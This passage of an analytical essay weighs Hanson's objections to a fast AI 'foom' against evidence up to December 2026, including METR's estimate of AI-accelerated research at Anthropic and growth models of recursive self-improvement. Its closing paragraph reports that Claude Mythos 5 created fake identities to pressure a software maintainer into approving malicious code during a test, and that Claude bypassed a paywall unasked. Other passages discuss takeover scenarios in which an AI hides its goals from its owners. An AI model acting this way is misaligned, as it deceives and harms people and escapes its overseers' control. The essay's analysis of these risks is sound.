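Other readers disputed several of the judgments. Networks can be averaged only if they share a starting point and early training, and one reader sided with Yudkowsky on this point because developers usually retrain their systems from scratch. This objection applies to learned content but not to methods, which other projects can copy and use to train their own systems. Methods matter more for foom, because a rival that has the leader's method no longer needs the leader's knowledge.

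The objections about computing power were stronger. One reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with future papers than with future chips. Another thought that better algorithms were by then contributing more than growth in computing power. A third pointed out that a laptop could run a good language model, though training one took far more computing power. The reply was that models small enough for a laptop were much worse than the best ones. Chips and algorithms also depend on each other, since researchers need computing power to test which ideas work. The record up to 2023 thus counts against Yudkowsky's basement computer, but it does not show how much a later AI could gain from better algorithms on hardware already in place.

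In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky gave the different example of GPT-3, saying that Hanson had not thought something like it should exist. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do many kinds of tasks without a separate design for each. Yudkowsky said that it generalized more, with a simpler architecture, than even he had argued it should. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars although no part of the brain evolved for car design. The scorer searched the ebook for the car example and could not find it. The ebook does contain Yudkowsky's prediction that human-level AI would work across many fields, but that prediction did not address how simple its architecture would be.

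GPT-3 is evidence partly against both men's views. Its design was simpler and more general than Hanson's picture of many specialized tools would suggest, and it improved on GPT-2 mostly through greater scale. This is close to what Hanson's sympathetic reader had asked for, a record of ability rising without a rise in complexity. But GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of content Yudkowsky had expected a good architecture not to need. Its successor, GPT-4, also fits Hanson's view of innovation in one respect, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed its advantage to hundreds of small improvements.

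One reader concluded from these disputes that if people have the evidence and still disagree about whether a prediction came true, its author may never have predicted anything definite. The score is therefore better evidence about particular claims, such as those on Cyc, than about which man to trust on foom.

### Hanson's later position

Hanson has changed his mind about details such as Cyc, but he has kept his main conclusions: foom is possible but very unlikely, human-level AI is probably far off, and most work on controlling it should wait. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, meaning a larger advance than smooth progress would produce, but saw similar lumps throughout the previous 70 years of computing. He argued that research is not very lumpy in general, since the most-cited papers in any field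 receive only a small share of citations.

Lumpiness affects how likely an early surprise is. Suppose human-level AI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on a single insight that could come at any time, the chance of getting it within 50 years is 1 − e^(−50/200), or about 22%. If it takes ten equally hard insights, one after another, the chance drops to about 1 in 3,600, and with thousands it is practically zero. But the odds also depend on how many insights remain. If nine of the ten had already been found, the last would take 20 years on average, and the chance of finding it within ten would be 1 − e^(−10/20), or about 39%. Hanson relied on the judgment of experienced AI researchers, who he said agreed almost uniformly that they were not close.

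Hanson also named evidence that could change his view, such as single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) again argued for waiting, on the grounds that people in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts.

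In a 2023 essay on which fears about AI are reasonable, Hanson put the chance of a foom that ends in human extinction at much less than one percent, because it combines too many unlikely assumptions. An AI must find a far faster way to improve itself that works across many tasks and through many orders of magnitude of improvement. It must also become an agent with its own goals, those goals must change radically, and its owners must fail to notice. Hanson added that large jumps, broadly useful technologies and long-kept secrets are each rare, and even rarer together.

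Multiplying the probabilities of such assumptions can produce a very small number. Five independent conditions with a 40% chance each have a joint chance of about 1%. But readers objected that an AI could have harmful goals from the start, so its goals would not need to change. Without that condition, the chance in this example rises to about 2.6%. The conditions may not be independent either, because a system able to improve itself very quickly might also be good at hiding what it was doing.

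Hanson defended much the same position in a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, Shapira put his own probability of doom at around 50% and Hanson's at under 1%. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis*, Hanson measured AI progress by the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and thought it quite possible that humans would still be better at some jobs in 2100. Shapira measured it by how many fields AI had entered and how well it performed in each.

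They also returned to the old question of brains and culture. Hanson called culture humanity's superpower, and said that economic growth had usually depended more on the spread of innovations than on their invention. Shapira replied that one part of a giant AI could pass an innovation to another in under a millisecond, so Hanson's own model implied explosive growth. This argument works for an AI that already does more thinking than all of humanity. A small project could spread its discoveries internally just as fast, but it would have few to spread, and most discoveries would still come from the rest of the world.

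Hanson also argued that small parts of the world rarely grow much faster than the whole for long, because they grow by trading with the rest. Shapira answered that horses stopped sharing in economic growth once people no longer needed them for transport. That example is a good reason to worry about people whose work machines can replace, but it does not show that one AI project could far outgrow all the others, since the human economy that stopped needing horses consisted of many competing firms and countries.

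Hanson has also offered a psychological explanation for fears about AI. He thinks the claim that AIs may become very different from us and very capable, perhaps very quickly, triggers a general fear of outsiders. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, agrees that the worry is about an uncontrolled other, and asks whether such fear is always a vice. Hanson returned to the theme in *Don't Other AIs*, posted on *Overcoming Bias* on 25 September 2026. Even if he is right about people's motives, his explanation doesn't affect how likely foom is, because people can fear a real danger for bad reasons.

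## How do the objections look against AI progress up to December 2026?

When Hanson reviewed *Life 3.0*, AI contributed too little to its own improvement for anyone to measure. By late 2026, AI systems write most of the leading developers' code and do a growing share of their research. Outsiders have begun to estimate how much this speeds up the developers' work.

### AI's part in improving AI

The most detailed estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also studied internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use and training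 compute (the computing power used to train models).

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

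A single jump could produce a similar average. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest type of model, with no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models do not fit that pattern. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before.

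METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the judgment of a few evaluators.

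Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In this account, a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments, and if the two matter equally, it rises only with the square root of labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra widens the range for software to between 2 and 3 times, so AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by roughly 4 to 9. The final estimate is about 10, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of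 about 12 times.

By the same rule, a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up software progress only tenfold if compute for experiments stayed fixed. This is a reason to doubt how fast Prometheus improves in the Omega story, where it does thousands of person-years of work on fixed hardware.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated AI research is a plausible cause. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk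 Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold with the models it had in mid-July.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

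These findings weaken one of Hanson's precedents. Douglas Engelbart's computer tools did not make his team radically productive, but Anthropic's tools appear to have made its researchers much faster at building the next ones. The findings also differ from Tegmark's picture of a tipping point at which machines take over the work of improving themselves, because AI is speeding up research while people still direct it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing goals. Bot Mutiny adds that METR found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that these could come soon.

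Observers disagree about what this partial automation means. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes one camp that expects full automation to follow and another that sees a mundane extension of existing software tools. If a tenfold gain in labour is anywhere near right, Anthropic's figures are already hard to reconcile with the second view.

### When the loop gains speed

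Even a large speed-up could level off. To produce an intelligence explosion through software alone, AI research would have to keep accelerating while the amount of compute stayed fixed. A simple growth model gives the condition. Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and let *L* be the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·L^λ

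The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is low if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β exceeds 1. At r = 1, software doubles at regular intervals, as in the equation for constant recalcitrance.

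With β = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is about 13% less time at r = 1.2 and 15% more at r = 0.8. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about 17 months at r = 1.2, 30 months at r = 1 and five years at r = 0.8. To fit ten doublings into one week at r = 1.2, the first would have to take about 29 hours. Research can therefore accelerate and still be much slower than in the Omega story.

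Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has considered what METR's findings imply for this loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three stages:

- *Better AI supplies more research labour.* Davidson finds this stage much stronger than expected, because about two years' worth of progress on the index produced a very large increase in labour.
- *More labour produces more total research effort, even without more compute.* Here the update is slight. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
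- *More effort produces better AI.* Davidson finds this a bit stronger, because some of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier than expected.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that the evidence could still go either way. Some good algorithms may only work, or may only be discoverable, at a larger scale of training, in which case software progress would slow once compute stopped growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

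The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the growth model, this puts r well below 1. He argues that maintaining the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that real research is harder than benchmarks. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

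Naam published this in September, and METR's assessment six weeks later undermined the last point. Davidson's analysis also implies, against Naam, that if progress has sped up, at least one stage of the loop must be stronger than it seemed, unless hiring or growth in compute for experiments also sped up. But one year of faster progress doesn't show that r exceeds 1. Anthropic was still adding staff and compute that year, and a loop with r below 1 can also produce a large temporary speed-up when AI first takes over much of the work. METR's report therefore weakens the support for Naam's central estimate but doesn't refute it.

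Other sceptics doubt that AI can learn to do research by practising on measurable goals. One critic of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that most of the work is turning fuzzy concepts into goals that an AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. This is a good answer for training models by known methods, but it is less convincing for choosing which new methods to try, where Anthropic says Claude still lags.

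### How soon and how fast

Many forecast timelines for advanced AI became shorter in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. They expect that in 2027 a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

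*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts somewhat slower progress, with AI as good as the best human AI researchers in a couple of years at most and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, whose earlier estimates Hanson called crazy, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. By contrast, the researcher Ege Erdil argued for timelines of decades on Patel's podcast in 2025.

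The shorter forecasts are not independent, since Lifland and colleagues and Patel both draw on METR's report. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's findings. Since the model missed by so much, it may have other errors, which could make its forecasts too early or too late.

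Still, the forecasts of November 2026 are many decades earlier than Hanson's 2019 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away. His position on timing has aged badly, but his doubts about a takeoff within hours or days have held up much better, because few people now expect one. In the fastest of these forecasts, AI that surpasses all experts arrives months after AI research is automated. That pace is near the slow end of what Hanson would count as foom, and he would count it only if one project left everyone else behind.

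### One design, a great deal of content

Hanson expected broadly capable AI to be a complicated combination of specialized tools. The leading models of 2026 are general-purpose, and a single one can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, which is closer to what Tegmark described. But developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

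Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tried to separate the effects of data and architecture on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Patel reports that better data explained more of the improvement than better architectures. This supports Hanson's view of what makes AI capable, but gives less support to his view of how fast it can improve. The data got better mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, and AI can do this kind of work without waiting for people to write more books.

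Anthropic's recent acceleration also points to better methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, so the company has probably been improving the efficiency of its software faster than before. This supports Tegmark's idea that better programs can get much more out of existing hardware. It need not conflict with Patel's result, because better methods of selecting and generating data can count as algorithmic progress.

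METR's finding does not show whether the gains came from a few deep insights or thousands of small ones, but there is some evidence for large ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers first refined these models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the method proved useful in many other fields. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, and rivals had their own within months. A large insight that spreads this quickly is evidence that progress is uneven, but also evidence against a lasting local advantage.

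General-purpose models are also not equally good at everything. Patel points out that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest generation of models, can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but cannot do a video editor's job. In Tegmark's scenario, Prometheus makes a successful animated film on its first weekend. Hanson therefore still has reason to doubt that a machine good at one kind of thinking would quickly master the rest. But GPT-6 is much better than GPT-3 at almost everything, so progress can be both broad and uneven.

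### Leads between developers

Even if better algorithms drive progress, researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the leading developers buy enormous amounts of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, more than twenty times the estimated cost of the Manhattan Project. A small, secret team with one room of computers could not compete at that scale.

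The same filing describes a business that resembles UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company whose tools improve one another. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to close the loop of recursive self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Hanson had asked what could persuade an investor to back such a plan, and Anthropic has raised $141 billion. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic sells its products along the way and has competitors with the same plan.

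Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The companies' commercial success has been less even. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. One firm can evidently grow much faster than another for years, but Anthropic has done so by selling to the rest of the economy, which is how Hanson expects leaders to grow.

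If AI progress accelerates, a lead of a few months may matter more than it does now, and could become decisive. A developer six months ahead of its rival is twice as capable if AI ability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Outsiders also cannot see the whole lead. The researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, and that they use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. A company that used such models only for its own research would come closer to the Omega Team's secrecy, but it would still have thousands of employees and at least one rival in a similar position.

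Secrets might not last long either. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as a way to avoid accelerating other developers, which suggests it thinks others could use what it knows. Lifland and colleagues believe that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. Theft would weaken the leader's advantage but also put a dangerous system in more hands, so the possibility of theft supports Hanson's case against a single winner more than his case for being relaxed.

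Events have partly supported Hanson's advice to wait for concrete problems, because AI systems have misbehaved before any takeover. Bot Mutiny describes a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, and an internal project in which Claude bypassed a paywall without being asked. Developers could learn a lot from such cases over a few decades, but if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, they have about a year.
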